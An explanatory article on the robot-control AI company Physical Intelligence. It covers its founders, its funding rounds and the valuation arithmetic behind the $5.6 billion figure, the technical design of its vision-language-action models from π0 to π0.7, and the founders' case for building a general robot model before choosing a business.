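# Physical Intelligence and its $5.6 billion valuation

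## What Physical Intelligence is and how it came to be valued at $5.6 billion

Physical Intelligence is a San Francisco company that trains artificial intelligence models to control robots. Other companies build the robots, and Physical Intelligence wants its software to run on any of them. Seven people founded it in early 2024, most of them robotics researchers from Google, Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley. In November 2025 it reportedly raised $600 million at a valuation of $5.6 billion. It raised money again in 2026 at a reported valuation of $11.5 billion. By October it was discussing another round at about $20 billion, and it had reportedly not yet earned any revenue.

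Robots have worked in factories for decades, but engineers usually set up each one for a single job, in a place arranged to suit it. A robot that moves boxes in a warehouse can't fold shirts. Physical Intelligence is betting that robots can be developed with the method behind chatbots, which is to train one large model on very varied data and then adapt it to each new job with little extra effort. For this to succeed as a business, the method has to work outside the laboratory, and the company has to keep a good part of the money the model brings in.

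### The founders

Karol Hausman, the chief executive, spent several years as a robotics scientist at Google, and Brian Ichter was a research scientist there, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Physical Intelligence Is Building a Brain for Robots*. Quan Vuong also came from Google. Sergey Levine is a professor at Berkeley, and Chelsea Finn is a professor at Stanford. Several of the group had worked on RT-2, an earlier Google model that turned images and text into robot movements.

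Of the other two founders, Lachy Groom was an executive at the payments company Stripe and then an investor in technology startups. Adnan Esmail, an engineer who has led hardware teams, came from the defence company Anduril. Early press coverage tended to leave out Esmail and Vuong, but *Physical Intelligence*, a page by Redpoint, one of the company's investors, lists all seven founders.

Hausman announced the company in a post on X on 12 March 2024, which PYMNTS reported. On the same day, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI-Backed Startup Is Building a Software Brain for Robots* (2024) described it as "formed this year". At that point it had backers and a plan, and was only beginning to build its models. Its first, π0, came out on 31 October 2024. (The company uses the Greek letter π, "pi", as its own short name and in the names of its models.)

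### What the company makes

Any robot that acts on its own needs a rule for choosing what to do next based on its camera images and joint sensor readings. When a robot learns this rule from data, roboticists call it a *policy*. For example, if a robot arm is folding a cardboard box and its camera shows one flap still standing up, the policy turns that image into a movement that pushes the flap down. Engineers wrote the rules for older factory robots by hand, often as a fixed sequence of positions, which works well as long as every box arrives in the same place.

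Physical Intelligence's policies are *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and output robot movements. The instruction lets one model do many jobs. Given the same image of a cluttered kitchen, the model needs to output different movements depending on whether someone has asked for clean plates or an empty counter.

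The company also wants each model to be a *robot foundation model*, meaning one large model that is trained on data from many tasks and robots and serves as the starting point for many uses. A VLA is not necessarily a foundation model, since a laboratory could train one for a single arm at a single table. π0 and its successors could qualify because their training data covers many robots and tasks.

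One robot may have a single arm bolted to a bench, while another has two arms on a wheeled base and different cameras, joints and grippers. Roboticists call the body that a model controls its *embodiment*. A model that works on one embodiment may fail on another, because the joint movements that lift a cup with one arm may knock it over with a different arm. Hausman says he wants to overcome this problem, and he describes the product as "a single generalist brain that can control any robot" on *Physical Intelligence*, a page by CapitalG, the fund that led the 2025 round.

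Training such a model takes data that hardly existed when the company started. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the web, but nobody had stored comparable amounts of data on robot movement. One way to get it is *teleoperation*, in which a person steers a robot remotely while a computer records what the cameras saw and how the arms moved. The model then learns to copy the recorded examples. Teleoperation can also mean that a person takes over remotely when a robot in use gets stuck, so a robot described as working by itself may still get human help.

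The training has two stages: *pre-training* on varied data from many tasks and robots, then *fine-tuning* on a smaller set of data for one task or one robot. Since 13 October 2026, outside developers have been able to do the fine-tuning themselves through a trial version of the company's API, a service that other companies' software can call over the internet. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes the steps in its profile *Physical Intelligence*. A developer uploads data from a robot and starts the fine-tuning on computers that Physical Intelligence manages. The adapted model stays on the company's servers and controls the robot through an online connection. The developer watches where it fails and collects more examples of those cases.

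The company's business idea also rests on the division into two stages. Pre-training is expensive, but the company pays for it once and can spread the cost over every later use. CapitalG makes this argument in its investment announcement, *Physical Intelligence* (2025), and adds that each later application should need little data. Experiments must determine how much data is needed, and CapitalG had just bought a large stake in the company when it wrote this.

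Groom has given a simpler reason for staying out of hardware. "What fundamentally makes humans interesting is the brain, not our hardware," he said in Maginative's *Physical Intelligence Raises $70M to Build AI-Powered Robots for Any Application*. Companies such as Tesla and Figure AI, by contrast, build both humanoid robots and the software that runs them.

### Three rounds of funding

Young companies usually raise money in rounds, selling new shares each time at a newly agreed price. The first is the seed round, and later rounds are named by letter.

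Physical Intelligence raised its $70 million seed round in March 2024. The New York venture firm Thrive Capital led the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Physical Intelligence raises $400M to create a brain* (2024). The other initial backers were OpenAI and the venture firms Khosla Ventures, Lux Capital and Sequoia Capital.

The Series A followed on 4 November 2024, four days after the release of π0, and raised $400 million. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, Thrive and Lux led the round. OpenAI invested again, and Redpoint Ventures and Bond joined. The company confirmed the amount and a $2.4 billion valuation to CNBC, whose story NBC New York published as *Jeff Bezos and OpenAI invest in robot startup Physical Intelligence*.

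Physical Intelligence reached the $5.6 billion valuation a year later, in its Series B round. Bloomberg Law's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) reported on 20 November 2025 that the company had raised $600 million. CapitalG, an independent growth fund owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, led the round. Lux, Thrive and Bezos put in more money, and the venture firm Index Ventures and the asset manager T. Rowe Price invested for the first time. Published lists of the investors differ slightly. Axios' *Pro Rata Premium First Look* (2025) adds a firm called Emergence, while The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025) adds Bond, Redpoint and Sequoia. According to The Robot Report, the company planned to spend the money on data collection, partnerships and hiring.

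The three rounds of $70 million, $400 million and $600 million add up to about $1.07 billion, which some reports round to $1.1 billion.

On its website, Physical Intelligence thanks nine backers. Seven are investment firms (CapitalG, Thrive, Lux, Khosla Ventures, Sequoia, Redpoint and Bond), and the other two are OpenAI and Bezos. Index and T. Rowe Price aren't listed, so the list is probably incomplete. Two of the listed backers have other ties to robotics. OpenAI has been hiring for its own robotics work, and CapitalG's parent, Alphabet, owns both Google DeepMind, where several of the founders used to work, and Intrinsic, a robot software company.

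### What the $5.6 billion measures

Nobody paid $5.6 billion for Physical Intelligence. The figure is a *post-money valuation*, the agreed worth of a company including the money that investors have just put in. Subtracting the new money gives the pre-money valuation, which is what the two sides agreed the company was worth before the deal:

$5.6 billion − $0.6 billion = $5.0 billion

The share of the company that the round's investors received is the new money divided by the post-money figure:

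$0.6 billion ÷ $5.6 billion ≈ 10.7%

A group of investors bought a little over a tenth of the company, and the $5.6 billion valuation applies the price they paid to the rest of the company as well. This assumes that all of the $600 million went to the company for new shares, as is normal, though founders and employees sometimes sell some of their own shares in the same deal.

The same subtraction clears up a disagreement about the valuation in the 2024 round. Most outlets give $2.4 billion, but DefiLlama's *Physical Intelligence* (2026), a page on a financial data site, gives $2 billion. Since the round raised $0.4 billion, the smaller figure is very likely the value before the investment and the larger one the value after it. The new investors would then have received $0.4 billion ÷ $2.4 billion, or about 16.7% of the company. Hughes (2024), in *Bezos, OpenAI-Backed Robotics Startup Raises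 $400M*, gives $2.8 billion. This is probably a mistake, since it equals $2.4 billion with the $400 million added a second time.

Early reports of the 2025 round may have involved the same ambiguity. In October 2025, The Information's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence in Talks to Raise at $5 Billion Valuation* gave a figure that exactly matches the later deal if it means the valuation before the new investment. In that case, the terms may not have improved between the talks and the signing.

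Physical Intelligence's post-money valuation was $2.4 billion in November 2024, and its pre-money valuation in the next round, in November 2025, was $5.0 billion. Each dollar invested in the Series A had therefore grown to about $2.08 on paper. Comparing the two post-money valuations, $2.4 billion and $5.6 billion, gives a multiple of 2.33, but this somewhat overstates the gain for existing shareholders because the later figure includes the new cash raised, which didn't make their shares worth more.

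The seed round reportedly valued the company at $400 million, but it isn't clear whether that included the $70 million raised. The seed investors bought 17.5% of the company if it did and 14.9% if it didn't. Each sale of new shares shrinks existing shareholders' portions, so after all three rounds founders and staff were left with (1 − 0.175) × (1 − 0.167) × (1 − 0.107), or about 61%, in the first case and about 63% in the second. By the end of 2025, outside investors had therefore paid $1.07 billion for about 37% to 39% of the company. Grants of new shares to employees would shift these figures a little.

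### From $5.6 billion to talks at $20 billion

On 27 March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026) reported that Physical Intelligence was discussing a round of about $1 billion. The round would value the company at more than $11 billion, including the new money, about twice its valuation four months earlier. Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm, was set to take part.

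A deal followed, but fewer details are available than for the earlier rounds. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, cites a later Bloomberg report that the company raised money at $11.5 billion "earlier this year". The best lead on the date and size is DefiLlama, which lists a $1.05 billion Series C on 21 May 2026 at a valuation of $11 billion. The amount fits the March talks well. The date is less certain, because DefiLlama also dates the Series B to 14 October 2025, five weeks before CapitalG announced it, and gives that round's valuation as $5.5 billion.

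If the round raised $1.05 billion and the $11.5 billion valuation includes that money, the company was valued at $10.45 billion before the investment and the investors bought about 9.1% of it. The round would also bring the total raised since 2024 to roughly $2.1 billion.

The list of investors is incomplete too. In March, Founders Fund was expected to join, but that doesn't prove it invested in May. By October, Bloomberg was describing Avenir, another investment firm, as an existing backer. Avenir isn't in any of the published lists for the first three rounds, so it may well have joined in this round.

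The latest talks became public on 27 October 2026. According to Dina's account of Bloomberg's story, Physical Intelligence was looking for at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, and Avenir and Lux were in talks to lead the round. Bloomberg's sources said that the opening of the API two weeks earlier had raised investors' interest. Earlier models also came out shortly before funding rounds or news of them, π0 four days before the Series A and π*0.6 three days before news of the Series B. These short gaps mean little, because negotiations over sums like these take weeks and investors can see results in private. Still, the company seems to publish its best work around the time it raises money, which is a reason to look closely at how it chose its demonstrations.

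As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported that the $20 billion round had closed. Sacra described it as unfinished on 27 October, and on 23 November DefiLlama still listed the May round as the company's latest. The $20 billion valuation is therefore still under discussion, and the last valuation at which investors reportedly bought shares is $11.5 billion.

### Which figures the company has confirmed

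The evidence behind these numbers is uneven, and the larger ones have the weaker support.

| Date | Amount | Lead | Reported valuation | Who stands behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 (seed) | $70 million | Thrive | $400 million | Press reports |
| November 2024 (Series A) | $400 million | Bezos, Thrive and Lux | $2.4 billion | The company, speaking to CNBC |
| November 2025 (Series B) | $600 million | CapitalG | $5.6 billion | CapitalG for its own role, unnamed people for both sums |
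| 2026, probably May (Series C) | About $1.05 billion | Unknown | $11.5 billion | Unnamed people for the valuation, DefiLlama for the date and amount |
| October 2026 (talks) | At least $1 billion | Avenir and Lux in talks | About $20 billion | Unnamed people |

The company publicly confirmed its 2024 valuation of $2.4 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos-backed Physical Intelligence raises $600M to improve its AI robot brains* (2025) noted that the company had not officially disclosed the next round when the news broke. CapitalG announced the same day that it had led the Series B, but did not give the amount or the valuation. Many outlets have since reported the $5.6 billion figure, but this adds less support than it might seem to, because much of the coverage relies on the same few anonymous sources. SiliconANGLE took the figure from Bloomberg and The Information, and The Robot Report took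 it from Bloomberg.

There is still little reason to doubt the $5.6 billion valuation. It is consistent with the earlier talks at $5 billion, and CapitalG, a lead investor, links from its page on the company to an article with the figure in the headline, which it would be unlikely to do if the number were far off. No named investor has backed the $11.5 billion figure in a comparable way. The report that the company has no revenue also comes from unnamed people, the same ones who described the talks at $20 billion.

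## How the models turn images and instructions into movement

Physical Intelligence's models grew out of RT-2, the Google model that five of the company's seven founders helped build. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) developed RT-2 so that robots could benefit from what a model can learn from the web. They started with a *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and outputs text, and trained it further to output movements.

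Each reply was a string of eight whole numbers. One indicated whether the task was finished, three moved the gripper through space, three rotated it, and one set how far it opened. The team divided the range of each of the seven movement numbers into 256 equal steps. After each reply, the robot made one small movement, its camera took a new image, and the model started the next reply. Because the movements were written as text, the team could use an existing vision-language model without adding new parts.

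The team also kept web images and text in the training data, which helped the model apply general knowledge to robot tasks. For example, it could work out that a rock would serve as a hammer. Its physical skills still came only from the recordings of 13 robots, collected over 17 months in an office kitchen.

RT-2 was slow. Language models output text in small units called *tokens*, one after another, and each token requires a full run through the model. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), produced one to three movements per second running on Google's remote computers. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five. Rounding every movement to one of 256 steps also made the movements somewhat less precise. That was enough to move a can across a table, but to fold a shirt, a robot has to adjust both arms many times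 a second as the cloth shifts.

### The two parts of π0

Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, replaced the strings of numbers with a separate part that produces movements directly. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built π0 on PaliGemma, an open vision-language model from Google with 3 billion parameters, which they chose partly because a small model can run quickly. They added an *action expert*, a new part whose 300 million parameters started from random values. The whole model had 3.3 billion parameters, about a seventeenth the size of the largest RT-2.

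For each prediction, π0 takes in two or three camera images, a written instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. The large part processes the images and the instruction. The action expert processes the joint angles and works out the movements, and it can draw on everything the large part has computed. The large part uses nothing from the action expert, so the computer can run the large part once and reuse the result while the action expert runs several times.

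The model describes every robot with a list of 18 numbers, enough for the largest robot in the training data, which has two six-joint arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. For smaller robots, the unused numbers are set to zero. This lets one model send commands to many types of robot.

### What π0 learned from

π0 learned by *imitation learning*, which means that training adjusted the model until its movements matched those in recorded demonstrations. The company had collected about 10,000 hours of demonstrations on seven robot configurations, covering 68 tasks. It defined a task broadly. Clearing a table counts as one task, even though it involves many kinds of dishes, cutlery and rubbish. Robots with two arms supplied about 88% of the company's data.

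Open datasets from other laboratories made up another 9.1% of the training mix. They included Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from 22 robots. Most of these recordings have only 2 to 10 movements per second, so they add little about fine handling, but they show many more objects and places.

Some tasks, particularly laundry folding, had far more data than others, so Black and colleagues weighted each combination of task and robot by *n*^0.43, where *n* is the number of examples. A combination with 100 times as much data as another therefore got only about seven times the weight.

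Pre-training on the whole mix then produced a base model that could do many tasks at a basic level. Fine-tuning used carefully selected demonstrations of one task, from 5 hours for the simplest to 100 hours or more for the hardest. Black and colleagues argue that a model needs both stages. The selected demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them doesn't learn to recover from one. The pre-training data contains many mistakes and recoveries, but much of the movement in it is slow or clumsy.

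Their experiments mostly support this. On hard tasks such as assembling a cardboard box and packing eggs, the model trained in both stages usually did better than a model trained in only one, and it earned more than half of the available points on every task. But each score averaged only 10 trials, and a robot that earns half of the points is far from reliable. Needing five hours of fine-tuning data fits the company's business idea well, but 100 hours is a substantial project for a customer with one task.

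### Flow matching

The action expert produces movements by *flow matching*, a method that starts with random numbers and turns them into a useful output in a few steps. In training, the computer takes a demonstrated movement *A* and some random noise *ε*, and mixes them:

*A*(τ) = τ × *A* + (1 − τ) × *ε*

Here τ runs from 0, where the mixture is pure noise, to 1, where it is the demonstrated movement. The action expert receives the mixture, images, instruction and joint angles, and predicts the direction from the noise to the movement, which is *A* − *ε*. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted direction and the correct one.

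When the robot is working, there is no demonstration to mix in. The computer picks random noise and asks the action expert for a direction, moves a tenth of the way, and repeats this until it has taken ten steps:

*A*(τ + 0.1) = *A*(τ) + 0.1 × predicted direction

Suppose that one elbow joint should move to 30° and the random start is −10°. The learned direction is 30° − (−10°) = +40°, and each step covers a tenth of it, or 4°. The value goes from −10° to −6°, then −2°, and so on through 26° to 30°. (The real model uses rescaled numbers instead of degrees. Black and colleagues also print the direction the other way round, as *ε* − *A*, but their own stepping rule reaches the target only with *A* − *ε*.)

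The model uses flow matching, rather than outputting an angle directly, because there is often more than one good movement. If half of the demonstrators moved an arm around a cup at 30° and the other half at −30°, a model that learned to give a single best guess would choose the average, 0°, and hit the cup. With flow matching, some random starts lead to 30° and others to −30°, and both get past the cup. The model takes several steps because the direction it predicts early on is a blend of the possible answers, and becomes more definite as the value moves towards one of them.

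The outputs are also no longer limited to 256 steps, so π0 can make finer movements than RT-2.

### Action chunks and the problem of delay

π0 predicts 50 movements at a time, and roboticists call such a run of future movements an *action chunk*. Most of the company's robots make 50 movements per second, so one chunk covers one second. All 50 movements go through the ten steps of flow matching together, which avoids the wait for one token after another.

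The robot normally uses only part of each chunk. In the π0 experiments, it carried out 25 movements, or half a second's worth, before switching to a new prediction. During that half-second it couldn't respond to anything new in the camera images. A robot that uses fewer movements from each chunk reacts faster, but it also has to switch chunks more often, and each switch can cause problems because the computer needs time to work out the next chunk.

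On a consumer graphics card, π0 took 73 milliseconds to produce a chunk. Processing the images took 14, the rest of the model's large part took 32, and the ten steps of the action expert took 27. A wireless link to a computer outside the robot added another 13. A robot that makes 50 movements per second starts one every 20 milliseconds, so it would make nearly four during the 73 milliseconds. The delay would disappear only if the computer could finish within a single movement, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) calls "practically unattainable".

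The simplest solution, which earlier systems used, is for the robot to stop and wait for the next chunk. This slows the work and makes the robot move differently from the smooth demonstrations it learned from. Alternatively, the computer can prepare the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one, but the two may not fit together. If the current chunk takes an arm over an obstacle and the next one goes under it, the arm jerks at the switch. Averaging the two could send the arm into the obstacle.

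Black, Galliker and Levine solved this with *real-time chunking*, described in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025). While the computer generates the next chunk, the robot keeps carrying out movements from the current one. The method fixes those movements as the start of the next chunk and generates the rest to continue from them, much as software fills in the missing parts of a damaged picture to match the intact parts.

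In the robot tests, the delay was about six movements. Suppose the robot carries out 25 movements between predictions. The first 6 movements of the new chunk are fixed, because the robot will have made them by the time the chunk is ready. The next 19 overlap with the rest of the old chunk, and the method pulls them towards the old plan, less strongly for later movements. The final 25 are new. This lets the robot respond to the latest images without suddenly changing course.

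Black, Galliker and Levine compared real-time chunking with other methods on six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable, in 480 trials that took 28 hours of robot time. They also added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds to imitate a larger model or a distant server. Real-time chunking worked as well with the added delay as without it. Robots that stopped and waited got steadily slower as the delay grew, and averaging between chunks shook the arms so badly that it triggered the robots' safety stops. Without added delay, real-time chunking still had the best average, but its lead was not statistically significant. It also raised the computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

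The method is therefore most useful when the delay is long. This suits the company's commercial plans, because customers of its trial API control their robots over the internet.

A later version, described in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025), moves the extra work into training. The model learns to continue from movements that are already fixed, so it needs less correction when the robot is working. π0.7 uses this version and was trained with simulated delays of up to 12 movements, or 240 milliseconds.

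### Faster training without losing web knowledge

Flow matching made π0 fast to run but slow to train. Language models train efficiently by predicting the next token, and the company wanted to train its models on movements the same way. RT-2's method of turning movements into tokens was a poor fit for quick, two-armed work. Each movement for a shirt-folding robot has 14 values, so at 50 movements per second, one second takes 700 tokens. Consecutive movements are nearly identical, so a model can do well in training just by repeating the previous one. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained on these tokens made no progress on folding a T-shirt.

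Physical Intelligence's action tokenizer, FAST, first compresses the movements. It uses the same mathematics as JPEG image compression, describing a signal as a sum of slow and fast waves. A smooth arm movement needs only a few of these waves, so FAST rounds the unimportant ones to zero. It then gives common combinations their own tokens, much as a language model has a single token for a common word. This reduces one second of shirt folding from 700 tokens to 53.

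A version of π0 with FAST performed about as well as the original after one-fifth of the computing time in training. But it was slower to run, because it had to output its tokens one by one through the large part of the model. Each second of movement took about 750 milliseconds to generate, compared with about 100 for the original.

In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) used each method where it worked best, which also fixed another problem with π0. When a model makes an error, training sends corrections back through all the parts that contributed to it. π0's action expert started from random values, so the early corrections it sent back to PaliGemma were of little use and disturbed what PaliGemma had learned from the web. In one test, Driess and colleagues told π0 to put a spoon in a bin, but it picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

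In the new method, the large part learns by predicting FAST tokens and answering questions about web images. The action expert learns flow matching at the same time, but the method blocks its corrections from reaching the large part. When the robot is working, only the action expert produces movements, so the model stays fast. On a table-clearing task, the original π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance, though each step of the new method takes about 20% more computing.

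Driess and colleagues also tried leaving the large part unchanged and training only the action expert. This fully protects the web knowledge, but the model scored 0% on shirt folding because PaliGemma had never learned what a robot needs to know about its surroundings.

The method's effect on how well the robots perform is less clear than its effect on training time. It did best on several of the company's own tasks. On DROID, an open set of robot recordings that many laboratories use, it scored 0.55 against 0.49 for π0, both plus or minus 0.09. Driess and colleagues also say the model's ability to follow instructions is still far from perfect. If the robots in the training data nearly always do the same thing in a certain scene, a model can learn to do it regardless of the instruction.

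### Subtasks and memory

An instruction such as "clean the kitchen" doesn't specify the steps. π0 did better when an expert gave it one step at a time, and it also improved, though less, when a separate vision-language model chose the steps. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, April 2025) built the choice of steps into the model itself. π0.5 first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then predicts an action chunk for it. The movements depend on the subtask, the current images and the joint angles, and not directly on the original instruction, so if the model chooses the wrong subtask, the robot may still carry it out well.

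One advantage of this design is that the two decisions can draw on different data. Web images can help a model recognise that a plate belongs in the sink, but they don't show how to grip it. Examples of gripping plates can come from a fixed arm in a laboratory, not just from robots in kitchens. The company also recorded people talking a robot through household jobs, which gave the model examples of good subtasks.

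π0.5 had about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes. This was the data closest to the job, but it was a small part of the training. In the first stage, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, including other robots and the web. The purpose was to get robots to work in homes that were absent from the training data. The model sends its target positions to a simple controller that moves the joints, and no separate program plans the path or checks for collisions, so avoiding obstacles is also up to the model.

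The next models kept this design. In November 2025, π\*0.6 added *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

Jobs with many steps also require some memory. A model that receives only the current image can't tell which closed cupboard it put the cups in, or whether it has already wiped the table. Physical Intelligence introduced a memory system called MEM in March 2026, and *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model of the same name uses it. For short-term memory, the model receives up to six earlier images from each camera, taken one second apart. The part of the model that processes images compresses them together with the current one, so the rest of the model has no more to process than it would with a single image.

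Six seconds is enough to notice that a cup has just slipped, but not to keep track of a whole recipe. Words can record longer spans in much less room than images. When π0.7 chooses its own subtasks, it can use a written record of the earlier ones.

### What goes into a π0.7 prompt

π0.7, which the company released in April 2026, has about 5 billion parameters. It combines Google's Gemma 3 vision-language model with an action expert nearly three times the size of π0's, and it needs only 5 steps of flow matching to produce 50 movements. Ai and colleagues put most of the new work into the instructions, however.

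Ai and colleagues wanted to train on much more varied data, including failed attempts, recordings of earlier models such as π\*0.6 at work, and videos people had filmed from their own point of view while doing everyday tasks. Plain imitation learning is risky with such data because the model copies the bad attempts along with the good ones, or produces a mixture of the two. The researchers therefore labelled each recording with how well it went. The model learns what a slow or clumsy attempt looks like, and when the robot is working, the prompt specifies a fast and careful one.

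| Part of the prompt | What it contains | Setting when the robot is working |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The whole job, such as peeling vegetables | From the user |
| Subtask | The next step, such as picking up the peeler | From a person or a model that chooses steps |
| Subgoal images | Pictures of how the scene should look a moment later | Optional, with new ones at least every four seconds |
| Speed | The length of the attempt, counted in movements | Faster than about 85% of recorded attempts |
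| Quality | A score from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot makes an error at this point | Always "false" |
| Control mode | Whether the model sets joint angles or the position of the gripper | Depends on the task |

The sample prompt for peeling vegetables sets the speed to 8,000, meaning the robot should finish in 8,000 movements, or 160 seconds at 50 movements per second.

The subgoal images show details that are hard to put into words. An instruction to open the fridge door doesn't specify how the gripper should hold the handle, but a picture can show it. A separate image generator makes these pictures from the current camera images and the subtask. It builds on BAGEL, an existing model with 14 billion parameters, which makes it nearly three times the size of π0.7. The two models run at the same time, so the robot doesn't have to stop while it waits for a picture.

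During training, Physical Intelligence randomly leaves out parts of the prompt so that the model also learns to work without them. Only a quarter of the training examples include subgoal images. When the model is given an image of the result, it only has to work out how to get from one picture to the next, which is much easier than deciding what to do.

Leaving parts out also makes it possible to strengthen the labels' effect. The computer predicts one direction with the speed and quality labels and another without them, then multiplies the difference by a weight and adds the result to the first direction. If the direction for a joint is +40° with the labels and +30° without them, a weight of 1.3 gives 40° + 1.3 × 10° = +53° for that step.

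To check whether the labels mattered, Ai and colleagues trained one version of the model without them and another without the recordings of earlier models at work. They compared these with the full model on tasks such as making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. Both versions did worse on every task, and the biggest difference was in *throughput*, the number of successes per hour. This is good evidence that the labels help the model learn from data of mixed quality, at least on tasks in its training data.

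For an unfamiliar task, a person can coach the robot by giving it one subtask after another. The person does the planning, while the robot controls its own arms. Ai and colleagues did this to have a robot load a sweet potato into an air fryer. They can then use the recorded instructions to fine-tune the model that chooses subtasks, so that the robot can do the job without a coach.

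## The case for building a general robot model before a business

Physical Intelligence developed its models before deciding how to make money from them. In late 2025, an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* asked Karol Hausman whether customers would get a finished robot or only a model. "The real answer is we don't know yet," he said.

He and his co-founders put off the decision on purpose. Their argument, which their investors largely share, has four premises:

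1. A lack of intelligence holds robots back more than a lack of good hardware.
2. One model trained on many tasks and robots will beat many narrow models, even at the narrow models' own jobs.
3. Once that model exists, each new use costs much less.
4. A company that commits early to one product will narrow its research and never build the general model.

If all four are true, the company should build the general model first and choose a business later. But any one of them could be false even if the others are true. A general model might be the best available and still need so much extra work for each customer that it saves nobody any money.

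### Intelligence before hardware

Hausman supports the first premise by pointing out that more than a decade ago, robots could clean a whole house if a person controlled them remotely, so their motors and grippers were already good enough. Sonya Huang of Sequoia suggested that better robot hands might now be making jobs such as dicing an onion possible. Hausman replied that robots with simple grippers could have chopped vegetables if they had been intelligent enough.

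This is good evidence of what robot bodies can do, but it doesn't show that they can do it all day at a price customers will accept. Hardware prices have at least fallen. Sergey Levine told the podcaster Patel, in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, that he used a $400,000 research robot in 2014, later bought arms for $30,000 each, and now works with arms that cost about $3,000. The 2014 robot had two arms and a wheeled base, so the drop for comparable hardware is smaller. Better software also lets cheaper hardware do the job, because a robot that can see its own mistakes doesn't need perfectly precise joints.

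### One model for many jobs

About a year before the company started, Quan Vuong led a project that asked 33 other robotics laboratories for their data. The team trained one model on all of it, then sent it to a few laboratories that had agreed to test it against their own systems. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), Levine says the model's success rate was 50% higher on average. For example, if a laboratory's own system succeeded 40% of the time, a 50% improvement would bring the rate to 60%. Levine says the result was a big part of the reason for founding the company.

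The result is impressive because the laboratories had tuned their systems to their own tasks. But Levine calls those tasks academic, and a company with thousands of hours of data on one job would be harder to beat.

In The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, Levine argues that a generalist model should do better than a specialist even in a warehouse. Most of what happens there is routine, but a model trained only on warehouse data has little to draw on when something odd occasionally happens. He thinks that even data on putting away cutlery in kitchens could help, though he admits that this sounds bizarre to people who automate warehouses. He cites machine translation as a precedent, because general language models translate better than systems built only for translation.

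So far, the benefit seems to come mostly from pre-training. Huang asked whether a robot that learned to press coffee grounds better also got better at folding boxes. Tobi Springenberg, a researcher at the company, replied, "In this specific case, no." He described reinforcement learning as a recipe that the company can apply to each job in turn. If this last stage of training is the expensive one, the company may have to pay for it again with every new job.

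### Cheaper new uses

In TWIML AI's *The Robots are Coming*, Levine says that each new robotics application has needed its own company or research laboratory. Emergence's *Laying the Foundation for a Billion Robots* (2025), an investor's account of why it bought shares, says that deploying a standard arm in heavy industry costs $150,000 to $200,000, about as much as the arm itself, because engineers have to plan, program and test every task on site.

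If a general model cut this cost from $175,000 to $35,000, it would save $140,000 per robot, and about 7,600 robots would save as much as the $1.07 billion Physical Intelligence had raised by the end of 2025. If the cost fell only to $140,000, saving that much would take about 31,000 robots. The third premise therefore depends on how large the saving is. Emergence says early pilots cut deployment from months to days, but it doesn't name the pilots or give their results.

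Physical Intelligence says its coffee robot once pressed the grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table, and that 30 to 50 corrected attempts fixed this. Benjie Holson, a former colleague of some of the researchers, published a list of household tasks that he thought would be hard for robots, including washing a frying pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. Levine says the company's model managed almost all of them after the team collected a little extra data, with no new research. These examples suggest that getting a robot to do a new task for the first time now takes little work, but they don't show how much work it takes to make the robot reliable enough for a customer.

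### The risk of choosing a product too early

Hausman bases the fourth premise on the history of robotics startups, which he says begin with a grand plan, pick one application to earn money, and then take shortcuts to make it work. They soon become companies that only do warehouse picking.

The choice of product also affects the data. A robot that welds cars might record a million welds a month, Levine says, but a model trained on them would learn little except how to weld cars. He prefers jobs that a robot can already do fairly well but that still go wrong in varied ways. He told Heater that the company's own deployments, such as building boxes at a chocolate factory across the street, were experiments, not serious commercial efforts. He also said that investors accept that the work will take a long time.

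Self-driving cars give this premise only partial support. In the 1990s, Levine says, engineers hoped to avoid the hardest problems by putting magnetic sensors along highways. The idea failed because roads are full of exceptions, and Waymo succeeded by dealing with the messy streets of San Francisco. Levine concludes that robotics companies should also take on the full problem. But Waymo built for one application, driving, so its success doesn't support delaying the choice of a product.

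Hausman expects working robots to become the company's largest source of training data, at a cost that is "basically negative" because the robots earn money while they record. But waiting to take on customers also delays that data. Physical Intelligence's rival Skild AI already has hundreds of robots in factories, according to *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026).

### The comparison with language models

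*The Physical Intelligence Layer*, published in February by Physical Intelligence (2026), compares the company's product to a language model offered through an API. Someone building an app that understands language can send text to an existing model and get an answer back, but a robotics developer has to build controllers, collect data and train models before starting on the application. Physical Intelligence wants to supply that missing layer.

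The comparison with language models fits the technology well, since the company builds its models on vision-language models and trains them in similar stages. It also fits how some people use them. Hausman says that after the company published its models, outsiders tried them in driving, surgery and farming, which the company hadn't expected. Trying a model is easier than getting good results from it, but language models spread in much the same way.

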